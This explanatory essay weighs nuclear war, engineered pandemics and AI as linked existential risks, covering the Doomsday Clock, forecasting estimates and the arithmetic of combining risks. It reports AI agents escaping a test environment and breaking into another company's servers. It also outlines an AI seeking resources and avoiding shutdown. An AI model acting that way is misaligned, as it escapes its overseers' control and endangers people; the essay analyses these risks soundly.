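# Nuclear, biological and AI threats as a combined existential risk, and how well societies can judge them

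## What is claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are human-made dangers that could each, on at least some accounts, kill people on a worldwide scale or end the human species. Nuclear weapons have posed such a danger since the middle of the twentieth century, and biotechnology and AI have done so more recently. In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. However, *Today’s AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, called the analogy with a nuclear attack misleadingly simple. Other scientists and commentators go further than the statement, arguing that the dangers make one another worse and that societies under this strain think too poorly to deal with them.

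### Two recent statements of the claim

*The Thought*, a 2026 essay by the American writer Claire Berlinski in the newsletter *The Cosmopolitan Globalist*, states the claim in full. She wrote it in response to news that AI agents OpenAI was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and that President Trump had ordered cuts to the annual American military exercises with South Korea. Berlinski concluded that humanity faces "a system of grave, correlated hazards" and might not get through the next two years. The hazards she lists include rivalry between nuclear powers, collapsing alliances, reckless biotechnology and climate change. She lists AI both as an existential risk in itself and as an accelerant of cyberattacks, bioterrorism and mass persuasion.

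Correlated dangers tend to rise and fall together, which can happen through a common cause even if neither affects the other. Berlinski means something stronger, since she later describes the risks as "not just concurrent" but interactive. In her account, broken alliances make it harder for states to agree on rules for AI, and AI-assisted cyberwar and disinformation make a disordered world more dangerous. She also claims that the internet and social media have fractured societies and caused a rapid decline in human intelligence, "leaving us unable to govern ourselves". She argues the geopolitical part of her case at length but gives the decline in intelligence little more than a sentence.

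The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a non-profit media organisation that veterans of the American atomic bomb project founded in 1945, takes a similar position in more official language. In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), published on 27 January, its Science and Security Board wrote that far too many leaders had grown "complacent and indifferent". Citing "this failure of leadership", the board set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, closer than ever before. It too connected the dangers, warning that AI might help someone design a pathogen against which people have no defence, and that the United States, Russia and China are building AI into their armed forces. It added that AI could spread disinformation and so undermine the "fact-based public discussions" that societies need to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The journalist Maria Ressa, a guest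 speaker at the announcement, spoke of an "information armageddon", as UChicago News reported in *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026).

### The Doomsday Clock

The Clock represents how close civilisation has come to destroying itself, in the opinion of the people who set it. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew it for the Bulletin's cover in 1947. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight partly because the position "looked good", according to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hands to three minutes to midnight. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, credit him with turning a static metaphor into a dynamic one. Rabinowitch decided every change until his death in 1973. The Bulletin's directors then took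 over until 2008, when they passed the task to a board of experts, as the Los Angeles Times recounted in *Nuclear threats?* (2023). The board now has eighteen members, who meet twice a year and consult colleagues in many disciplines.

Daniel Holz, the physicist who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, told the podcast host Liron Shapira in a 2026 interview that members ask whether the past year made things better or worse, then settle on a time by "informed discussion and consensus", with "no math involved". Holz has his own rough estimate of the probability of disaster, which he keeps separate from the Clock. He would like to develop an equation that could inform the setting, but the board does not yet have one. Lawrence Krauss, a physicist who chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, called the number "frankly arbitrary" in remarks quoted by Gizmodo (2022). *Doomsday Clock moves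 closer to midnight* (The Conversation, 2015) describes the Clock as "not a measurement of time, probability or distance" but a gauge of its keepers' sense of urgency.

The Doomsday Clock's past settings suggest that it does not measure the probability of catastrophe. The hands stood furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, twelve times the present 85 seconds, but the board has no rule for converting that ratio into a twelvefold rise in likelihood. Mediaite's hostile opinion piece *Stop Taking the ‘Doomsday Clock’ Seriously* points out that the Clock stood at seven minutes during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and at twelve a year later. A measure of probability should have risen sharply during the crisis. Even Joseph Cirincione, an arms-control specialist sympathetic to the Clock, wondered what a move of a few seconds could mean when he spoke to 404 Media for *The Doomsday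 Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026).

The setting is still some evidence about the direction of events, though not about the size of the danger. It reflects the view of eighteen specialists who follow these subjects closely and think that 2025 was a bad year.

### Einstein, Russell and the lag in thinking

People began complaining that human judgement had not kept up with human power soon after the first atomic bombs. In May 1946 Albert Einstein telegraphed several hundred prominent Americans to raise $200,000 for a public education campaign. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 25. maj 1946*, a Danish peace archive's chronology, reproduces the *New York Times* report of the telegram. Einstein wrote that the power of the atom "has changed everything save our modes of thinking" and that people with the power to make great decisions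 had not yet perceived the crisis. The following January his committee, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1947), wrote in an appeal for help that atomic energy could be controlled only through the "aroused understanding and insistence" of the world's peoples.

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), signed by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and ten scientists, including Einstein, gave reasons why people were slow to grasp the danger of nuclear war. It became the founding document of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. The signatories wrote, "We have to learn to think in a new way." They argued that the public, and many people in authority, still pictured nuclear war as the destruction of cities, although fallout from hydrogen bombs might kill everyone. They also thought the word "mankind" felt so vague and abstract that people hardly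 grasped that they and their grandchildren were in danger. They cited no studies to support these explanations, but reported that among the experts they had consulted, "the men who know most are the most gloomy". They took this as a sign that how worried people were depended on their knowledge rather than their politics.

In Einstein and Russell's account, people in 1946 reasoned about as well as they ever had but had failed to adapt to the bomb, which made that standard of reasoning inadequate. Berlinski and the Bulletin add that some of the new technologies make people reason worse than before. Supporting the first claim requires evidence that ordinary reasoning is inadequate for the danger, while supporting the second requires evidence that reasoning has declined over time and a reason to attribute the decline to the technology.

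### The main terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) quotes and builds on. One example is mirror life, cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. In December 2024, scientists from nine countries urged that no one make them. According to the Bulletin's board, these cells could plausibly evade the normal controls on growth, spread through all ecosystems and eventually cause the widespread death of humans, other animals and plants.

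A *global catastrophe* is a worldwide disaster that humanity could survive. An example is a pandemic that killed one person in ten and left the others able to rebuild. Forecasting studies often use that death toll as their threshold. Russell and his fellow signatories distinguished recoverable from unrecoverable disasters in 1955, when they wrote that the world might recover within a few centuries if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, but would not recover from universal fallout.

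Not everyone uses the words this way. Holz told Shapira that the Clock refers to the end of civilisation, after which some people may live on without electricity or functioning governments. Such a collapse is existential in the strict sense only if the survivors' descendants could not recover. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in Rotterdam, counts civilisational collapse as existential whether or not recovery is possible. People who give different figures for existential risk may therefore have different events in mind.

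A *risk factor* is a condition that raises existential risk but is not itself an existential catastrophe. The Bulletin's board gives the example of nationalistic autocracy. It does not consider this an existential threat but calls it "a threat accelerant" because autocratic governments cooperate less and answer to fewer people.

*Compound risk* is the risk that events which are survivable on their own prove fatal or irreversible together. The Rotterdam speaker imagined a very deadly pandemic that spreads through international trade. Governments cut back transport in response, and the cuts combine with the effects of climate change to cause famines across the world. Collapse results only from the combination of these events. The speaker then asked which of them was the "direct" risk, a question that seems to have no good answer.

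*Collective judgement* is how a group, institution or society gathers information, weighs it and decides. For example, the members of the Bulletin's board consult, argue and agree on a time for the Doomsday Clock. The term refers only to this process, because a government can weigh the evidence well but lack the power to act on it, or weigh it carelessly and still get a good result by luck.

Liu and colleagues take three more terms from the study of disasters and write them as a product:

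Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In an earthquake, the hazard, or external source of harm, is the earthquake itself. Vulnerability is a weakness in whatever it strikes, such as buildings that collapse at that magnitude or a city government that cannot organise a rescue. Exposure is the contact between the two, which here means that the city stands in an earthquake zone. Because the terms multiply, the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. For example, a violent earthquake under an empty desert kills nobody. The formula is a way to think about risk rather than calculate it, since none of its terms has a unit. Liu and colleagues also allow for hazards so extreme that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable.

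In this scheme, poor collective judgement is a vulnerability. Liu and colleagues list ingrained distrust of governments and the lack of effective global institutions as vulnerabilities. They also suggest that AI-driven propaganda, cyberattacks and unemployment could damage international cooperation so badly that humanity would lose some of its ability to handle other dangers, including synthetic biology. AI would then enter the formula both as a hazard and as a cause of vulnerability. The Conversation's *The Doomsday Clock is still at 90 seconds to midnight* calls AI a "threat multiplier" for nuclear and biological weapons, and says it could be a "vulnerability multiplier" if disinformation leaves democracies struggling to function. The double role matters because the formula multiplies hazard by vulnerability. If a technology raised each by half, to use invented numbers, the risk would grow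 to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times its former size, while an analyst who looked only at the hazard would expect 1.5 times.

### Four propositions

The claim that Berlinski and the Bulletin make contains four propositions, which need separate evidence:

1. Each danger is serious.
2. The dangers interact, so that one makes another more likely or more harmful.
3. Societies judge the dangers poorly, partly because the dangers themselves impair collective judgement.
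4. This impairment makes responses worse.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Dangers can be serious without interacting. The May 2023 statement placed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and its signatories could have fully agreed with it without believing that any of these affects the others. The philosopher Toby Ord takes extinction risks very seriously but, as the Rotterdam speaker reports, argues that a single risk is more likely to strike than two or more together. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for policymakers, assumes that AI worsens existing cyber, biological and nuclear risks.

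Dangers can interact even in a society that judges them well. Holz described to Shapira an AI system with control over nuclear weapons that malfunctions and launches them. The malfunction would link AI to nuclear war however well informed the public was. A government might knowingly accept a small risk of this for a military advantage, so installing such a system would not necessarily be foolish.

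Societies have not always misjudged nuclear danger. President Kennedy feared that perhaps 25 states would have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. Beard and Bronson count ten that have ever built them, including South Africa, which later disarmed. By some estimates, as many as 56 states have at some time had the capability to start a programme. This restraint is evidence against the view that societies cannot reason about nuclear danger at all. However, Berlinski would credit much of it to American alliances, which could have limited the spread of weapons without anyone reasoning especially clearly.

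Finally, impaired judgement could leave governments' responses no worse, because something else determines what they do. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto predicts that both sides would start building hydrogen bombs as soon as a war broke out, whatever they had promised in peacetime, because a side that abstained would lose. Leaders who understood the danger perfectly would face the same choice. Berlinski, though alarmed about intelligence, writes that American politicians understood at least some of the time what Trump was doing to the alliances, but kept quiet because they would have suffered personally for opposing him. The Bulletin's "failure of leadership" could mean that leaders are complacent and have misjudged the danger, in which case better information might change their minds, or that they are indifferent and may have judged it correctly but put other aims first.

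## How likely is each danger, and what do they add up to?

A danger could kill most people and still not be existential. More than eight billion people live in almost every climate, some of them on remote islands, so the last survivors would be much harder to reach than the first billion victims. In a review of the research, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that extinction from any cause would require events that have been very improbable in the past or have never happened. The routes to extinction that researchers propose for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI all include at least one step that nobody has observed.

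### Nuclear war

The blast, heat and fallout of a nuclear war would kill people mainly in and around the countries that fought it. The main danger to people elsewhere would be a colder climate. Burning cities would give off soot, and the heat of very large fires could carry it into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. There it would block sunlight for years. The ground would cool, growing seasons would shorten and harvests would fail, even in countries that had taken no part in the war. Researchers call this a *nuclear winter*.

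*Ending Nuclear Weapons, Before They End Us* (Abbasi, 2025), an editorial that many medical journals published at the same time, treats preventing nuclear war as a matter of public health. Progressive Hub's *The nuclear-armed states must eliminate their nuclear arsenals before they eliminate us* quotes estimates of the death tolls. A "limited" war with hundreds of weapons could kill 120 million people outright and put two billion at risk of famine. A large war between the United States and Russia could kill 200 million or more in the near term, and the nuclear winter that followed could kill five to six billion.

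Even at the highest of these figures, more than two billion people would survive. So many deaths would be by far the worst disaster in history, but not an existential one if the survivors could eventually rebuild. Some of them would be in fairly favourable places such as Australia and New Zealand, which are far from the most likely targets, export food in normal years and are surrounded by seas that would reduce the cooling.

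The least certain step is how much soot would reach the stratosphere, which would depend on how much of each city burned, whether separate fires merged and how high the smoke rose. Nobody can test this, and we can learn little about the effects of hundreds of bombs from the two dropped on Japan in 1945. The famine would also depend on people's choices. Farmers could slaughter livestock and leave the grain for people, and governments could ration food or keep exporting it, but they might just as easily hoard it. The United Nations General Assembly has set up a 21-member scientific panel to study the physical and social effects of nuclear war, and Abbasi expects its final report in 2027.

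A person can therefore consistently think that a nuclear war is fairly likely this century and that human extinction from one is very unlikely. Estimates of the two differ so much that a reader who confuses them can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Engineered pandemics and mirror life

Natural disease has probably never come close to ending the human species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If all natural causes together had carried a 1 in 100 chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 500 million. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, it would have been about 1 in 7. So the natural risk is very likely well below 1 in 100 per century.

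This reasoning does not cover pathogens that people design. Evolution does not select viruses for how many people they kill, but someone who wanted a weapon could try to make a virus that spreads easily and kills most of the people it infects. They could also release it in many places at once. Such a pathogen could also escape from a laboratory by accident.

The main reason to doubt that the disease would cause extinction is that it would have to reach everyone. Once people knew about it, they would hide from one another and governments would close borders. Islands could shut themselves off, and some people might be naturally resistant. Also, the governments that have run biological weapons programmes had no wish to kill their own populations. A few small groups have wanted to kill as many people as possible, but they have generally lacked the skill. This obstacle would shrink if technology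 made the skill easier to acquire.

Mirror life, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, would evade some of these defences. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, and the enzymes that organisms use to digest each other also depend partly on molecular shape. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape both immune attack and digestion. Hiding from other people would offer little protection, since the bacterium could also live in soil and water and infect crops and animals.

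However, nobody has made a mirror cell, and it is uncertain whether one could find enough digestible food outside a laboratory. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, an international panel that spent more than three years comparing long-term dangers, left mirror life out as "too early to include", according to *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, the notes to a podcast from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The most recent large survey of threats therefore does not assess a danger that some biologists consider existential, though the omission is not evidence that mirror life is safe.

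### AI

People could use AI to cause a catastrophe, or they could lose control of it. The Lancet Commission puts both under the heading "malicious use", although a system that escapes control need not have a malicious user. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* lists the kinds of misuse the Commission describes, including the design of biological weapons, nuclear weapons operated autonomously by AI, and ransomware against hospitals and banks worldwide. Ransomware would not kill everyone, and the other two would do so through a pandemic or a nuclear war, so the doubts about those dangers apply here too.

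People could also lose control of an AI system. The Commission has in mind a system that can do most things people can do, acts on its own and has goals its makers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off. The system could therefore pursue these as subgoals without being asked to, and might then treat people as an obstacle. According to the Commission, the danger would be greatest if the system gained access to financial networks, infrastructure or physical tools.

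Each step in this argument is open to doubt. The makers might succeed in giving the system the goals they wanted, or notice in time that they had failed. The system would also depend on people to generate electricity and replace broken parts, so killing them would be self-defeating until machines could do that work. People who take the risk seriously reply that a capable system could wait until then. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, the episode that prompted Berlinski's essay, took an early step by entering computers outside their test environment, but no system has come close to taking the later steps. According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, the Commission itself notes that "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude" has yet occurred.

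CNN also mentions that Anthropic, a leading AI company, warned in its share offering that its models could pose a "catastrophic or existential risk to humanity". This is weaker evidence than it might appear, because companies list even remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves against lawsuits, and the warning includes no probability.

Unlike nuclear and biological threats, an AI system could take permanent control while keeping people alive. This would still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost its future potential. It therefore counts toward estimates of existential risk from AI, but not estimates of extinction risk.

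### The estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known set of figures in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. With other dangers included, his total was 1 in 6. These are his judgements after reading the research and talking to specialists, rather than calculations, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. He also assumed that humanity would make some further effort to protect itself, which lowered the figures.

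Cremer and Kemp object to the definition of existential risk behind such figures. They argue that the field mostly defines it as the loss of a very large amount of value, and that its idea of value comes from a particular set of utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist beliefs that most people do not share. The objection affects AI most, since two people could agree about everything an AI system would do and still give different probabilities of existential catastrophe, because they disagreed about whether the resulting world had lost its potential. Forecasts of extinction avoid this problem, but they leave out some outcomes that nearly everyone would consider terrible.

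From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included questions about extinction. The 169 participants were either experts on the dangers or superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, in which participants earned credit for accuracy and for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, add prize money, and let the two groups converge.

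The experts and superforecasters did not converge. According to the organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert ended up estimating a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

The experts' median was about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests that the experts expected roughly three in ten catastrophes to end in extinction, and the superforecasters about one in nine. This is only a rough guide, because no single participant need have held both median views. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what would happen after a disaster had begun, which is also the part of each route with the least evidence.

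Both groups' forecasts may be biased. People who think extinction is likely have more reason to become experts on it, so the experts may have been unusually worried before they began studying it. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and a habit of expecting little to change works well over a year but could fail over eighty.

The Lancet Commission presented its findings on 11 October 2026, at a session that the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* announced. It found "extinction potential" in two of 17 threats, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI. The other 15 include obesity, smoking and low educational attainment. Christopher Murray, the Commission's co-chair, explained the method in a podcast from IHME (2026), the health research institute in Seattle that he directs. For most threats,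 the Commission looked at which countries had done best and worst over roughly the past 35 years. It then asked what would happen by 2100 if the whole world followed the best or the worst path. The difference in years of healthy life is what it calls the *amenable burden*:

Amenable burden = healthy years lost on the plausible worst path − healthy years lost on the plausible best path

Comparing countries works well enough for obesity, because some have kept the increase small and others have not. No country has a record of AI catastrophes or nuclear famines to compare. Murray said the Commission could not build statistical models for these two threats. Instead, it used probabilities given by experts, ordinary citizens and superforecasters, which varied very widely, and did some modelling of its own from records of nuclear near-misses.

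The Commission's finding on AI therefore contains no independent measurement of how likely extinction is. Murray did not say which forecasts it used. The three groups he listed are the same kinds of people the Forecasting Research Institute questioned for its tournament, so some of the probabilities may come from the tournament. But CNN writes that the Commission "worked with" forecasters, which could mean a new survey. If the Commission did use the tournament's answers, anyone who cites both as separate evidence counts the same opinions twice. The description of the two dangers as unlikely comes from the editors of *The Lancet*, not the Commission. They wrote in an editorial that the likelihood of both "remains low".

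The Commission puts the loss from AI at about 10.4 billion healthy years by 2100, according to CNN, or about one year for each person in a world of ten billion. If ten billion people all died in 2075, they would lose 250 billion years by 2100, so the Commission must have either given extinction a small weight or estimated the harm from something much less severe. Its figure also leaves out everything after 2100, when most of the loss from an existential catastrophe would occur. Murray's ranking by amenable burden, which puts obesity first, therefore does not show which danger is most likely to end humanity. He insists that the Commission did not mean it as a ranking for policy.

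| Source and date | Method | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | One author's judgement after reviewing the research | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | AI 1 in 10; engineered pandemics 1 in 30; nuclear war 1 in 1,000 |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022: experts | Median forecast after four stages of discussion | Any cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe 20%; extinction 6% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022: superforecasters | Median forecast after four stages of discussion | Any cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe 9%; extinction 1% |
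| Lancet Commission, 2026 | Other people's forecasts, with some modelling of nuclear near-misses | Threats to health, 2025 to 2100 | "Extinction potential" in AI misuse and nuclear conflict |

The rows measure different things and divide the dangers differently. The Commission counts a pandemic that someone designed with AI as malicious use of AI, but it could fall under engineered pandemics in Ord's list. So the Commission does not contradict Ord when it leaves engineered pandemics out of its two extinction threats.

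### Why nobody can check the numbers

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes. A weather forecaster gets a new outcome every day, but human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecast. If humanity survives to 2100, the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1% will both look reasonable, since both groups thought survival much more likely than extinction.

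The historical record is of little help in judging dangers this new. More than one country has had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no nuclear war has broken out in those 77 years. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, there would be a 46% chance of going 77 years without one. At 0.1% a year, there would be a 93% chance. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate, but over a century 1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of war and 0.1% to less than 10%. Near-misses add some information, but using them requires guessing how many would have led to war in slightly worse circumstances.

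Murray also told IHME that a forecast can turn out wrong because it changed policy. If a government read that a pandemic was likely, spent heavily on prevention and then had no pandemic, the forecast might still have been good. The Commission responded by giving a range of plausible futures instead of predicting which one governments would choose.

People who defend the numbers reply that governments have to decide how much to spend on each danger anyway, and a government that spends nothing is treating the probability as negligible, even if nobody writes it down. Words are not obviously safer. "Low", the word in *The Lancet*'s editorial, could mean 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000, and readers who assumed one figure would want very different policies from readers who assumed the other. The tournament's organisers accept that both groups may be wrong, and claim only that the figures help people see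 where they disagree.

One can also test forecasters on nearer questions and trust the more accurate ones on distant questions. The tournament's organisers planned for this. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers, on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and progress in AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on the questions that resolved by mid-2025, so accuracy on those questions gives no reason to prefer 1% to 6%. Even if one group had done clearly better, that would have shown only that it was better at predicting events a few years ahead, which may be a different skill from predicting distant ones.

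Opinion about these dangers can also change greatly even when no catastrophe has occurred. Murray said that policymakers laughed at the idea of someone using AI to build a biological weapon when the Commission began its work three years earlier, but that the idea is no longer a fringe one. Advances in AI since then may well justify the shift, but a probability based on expert opinion will change whenever that opinion does.

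Given these defences, the numbers are reasonable evidence that people who have studied the question, including some who are sceptical by habit, put the risk of extinction this century well above zero. But they are not enough to tell whether the risk is 1%, 6% or something higher.

### Adding the dangers together

Ord's three figures are still useful for working out how dangers combine, because the arithmetic is the same whether or not the figures are right. Out of 3,000 equally likely versions of the next hundred years, his estimates imply an existential catastrophe from AI in 300, from an engineered pandemic in 100 and from nuclear war in 3. The total number of futures with a catastrophe depends on how much these groups overlap. Humanity can go extinct only once, so a future belongs to two groups if either danger would have been enough by itself.

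If no future contains more than one of the dangers, 403 futures end badly. If the dangers are independent, so that the presence of one doesn't change the chance of another, about 393 do. If the pandemics and nuclear wars occur only in futures that would end badly anyway because of AI, 300 do.

| Relation between the dangers | Calculation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 1/10 + 1/30 + 1/1,000 | 13.4% |
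| Independent | 1 − (9/10 × 29/30 × 999/1,000) | 13.1% |
| Smaller risks arise only where the largest does | 1/10 | 10% |

The first and last rows are the limits. For any list of dangers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one must satisfy

largest p ≤ chance of at least one ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …

with a ceiling of 100% if the sum goes above that.

If the probability of each hazard stays fixed, positive correlation moves the total risk towards its lower limit. Bad outcomes tend to occur in the same futures, which leaves more futures with none. Correlation therefore makes it more likely that humanity escapes every hazard, even though Berlinski's phrase "grave, correlated hazards" sounds worse than a list of separate ones.

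She could be right to worry for two other reasons. The first is that the dangers might raise one another's probabilities, as she also claims, so the figures would not stay fixed. The second is compound risk, in which humanity could survive either of two disasters but not both. If each disaster has a 10% chance of happening and they are independent, the chance of both is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If they always happen together, the chance of both rises to 10%, but the chance of at least one falls from 19% to 10%. Correlation therefore makes humanity safer if one disaster is enough to destroy it, but less safe if it takes two.

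The total of Ord's estimates depends less on how the dangers correlate than on the uncertain figure for AI. Going from no overlap to complete overlap changes the total by 3.4 percentage points. If the dangers were independent, the total would be 6.6% if the AI figure were three times too high and 32.4% if it were three times too low. Someone who wanted a better estimate of the combined risk would therefore learn more from studying AI than from studying how the three dangers correlate.

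Ord discusses some surprising effects of combining risks in an appendix to *The Precipice*. Adding the separate risks together gives a worse estimate of the total as the risks grow. Four independent risks of 50% add up to an impossible 200%, while the true chance of at least one is about 94%. Removing the risks one at a time also brings increasing returns, as the total falls from 94% to 88%, 75%, 50% and then zero. The small effect of removing the first risk is therefore a poor reason for a government to stop there.

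Large risks can also deserve more than their proportional share of effort. If two independent risks of catastrophe are 90% and 10%, the total risk is 91%. Removing the smaller risk lowers the total by 1 percentage point, while removing the larger one lowers the total by 81 points, although the larger risk is only nine times as likely.

At Ord's estimates, these effects are mild. If his three dangers are independent, removing AI would lower the total by 9.7 percentage points, removing engineered pandemics by 3.0 and removing nuclear war by less than 0.1, which is close to their separate probabilities. If the dangers overlapped completely, however, preventing every engineered pandemic would not lower the total, because AI would have caused a catastrophe in each of those cases anyway. Preventing the AI catastrophe would still lower the total from 10% to 3.3%, but no further, because the pandemics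 would remain. Removing nuclear war makes almost no difference in either case, but this counts only the catastrophes it would cause directly. It would matter more if a nuclear war, or the fear of one, made the other two dangers much more likely.

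## Does each danger make the others more likely?

Ord's estimate for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 over a hundred years, covers only the catastrophes that the war itself would cause. He thinks war between great powers adds far more to the total risk through its effects on other dangers. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about his book, he guessed that existential risk over the next century would fall by about a tenth if such a war were certain not to happen. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points, roughly seventeen times his figure for nuclear war alone. He reasoned that governments with no great war to prepare for would build fewer weapons and cooperate better on everything else.

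One danger can make another more likely, as when rivalry over AI leads two nuclear powers into war. A shared cause can also make several dangers more likely at once. Hostility between the United States and China, for example, could weaken agreements on nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI. Two disasters that people could survive separately might be fatal together. But one danger can also make another less likely, as when a government frightened by one epidemic builds the laboratories that stop the next.

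Dangers can also threaten humanity in the same way without affecting each other. Ord notes that asteroids and supervolcanoes would threaten humanity mainly by causing a long winter, as nuclear war would. A nuclear war doesn't make an eruption more likely, but a large store of food would help after either.

### Measuring a risk factor

Ord measures a risk factor by imagining the world without it:

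Risk due to a factor = total existential risk as things stand − total existential risk without the factor

The result has the same unit as the risk from an asteroid or a virus, so people can compare them directly. Ord told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about existential risk tend to admire someone who works on asteroids, but see someone trying to calm relations between America and China as doing something else. Yet he puts the risk from asteroids far below 1% per century, so by his measure the person trying to calm relations may be working on the bigger problem.

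The figures for different factors can add up to more than the total risk. Suppose that 10 futures in 100 end in catastrophe, and that 6 of those 10 require both hostile great powers and a reckless AI company. Removing either the hostility or the recklessness would prevent those 6 catastrophes, and removing both would prevent no more. Each factor therefore accounts for 6 percentage points of risk, and the two figures add up to 12, though the total risk is only 10.

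Nobody can test how this century would go without a great-power war, so Ord is multiplying two guesses: the total risk and the tenth of it he attributes to such a war. His conclusion is fairly robust, though. Even if great-power war accounted for only a hundredth of the total risk, it would contribute 0.17 percentage points, more than the 0.1 points he gives nuclear war directly.

Ord also worries that the idea of a risk factor is too easy to use. Better education probably lowers existential risk a little, as do many other things people already consider worthwhile, so anyone can present a favourite cause as a way to save humanity. Lists of linked hazards such as Berlinski's have the same problem. Anyone can think of a way that collapsing alliances or climate change could make almost any danger worse, but showing that the effect is large is much harder.

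A risk factor matters most when it acts on a danger that is already large. Ord considers a 1 in 20 chance that climate change becomes extreme enough to multiply some other risk by ten. This would add less than 0.005 percentage points to the total if the other risk is a natural pandemic, which he puts at 1 in 10,000 per century, but 1.5 points if it is an engineered pandemic, which he puts at 1 in 30. Ord suggests that even the moderate warming most people expect could strain governments enough to raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by about a tenth. On his figures, that would add about 1.2 points. His overall guess for climate change as a risk factor is lower, between 0.1 and 1 point, and he calls all these numbers rough.

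### When survivable disasters combine

Compound risk requires at least two disasters, and Ord doubts that it adds much. If two independent disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. Compound risk could still matter because milder disasters are more common. Suppose that each has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in a form that is survivable alone but fatal in combination with the other. The chance of both is then 1 in 100, which Ord points out is no higher than the chance of a single disaster severe enough to be fatal by itself. In this example, compounding raises the total risk from about 2% to just under 3%. That increase is substantial, but it assumes that every such combination is fatal.

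Two disasters are more likely to happen together if the first causes the second, as the pandemic causes famine in the Rotterdam speaker's story. If the pandemic has a 1 in 100 chance and would lead to famine half the time, the chance of both is 1 in 200, fifty times higher than for Ord's two independent disasters. Ord accepts that the argument would hold if the correlation were strong enough. He says he has had trouble finding a convincing example, that few people have looked for one, and that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk take such combinations much more seriously than he does.

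His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suspected that people overrate such stories because added details make them more vivid, even though each added event makes a story less likely. Ord thought this might be true but warned that anyone who knows the research on bias can find a bias to explain away any view. Wiblin's suspicion is a good reason to ask for the probability of each step, but it doesn't show that the probability is low.

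Writers on global risk often use the word *polycrisis* for a group of crises that become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. Crises can become entangled through a shared strain, such as high food prices, or when one sets off another. They can also form a feedback loop, in which each makes the other worse. For example, a poor harvest might lead to a war, which might then keep farmers from planting.

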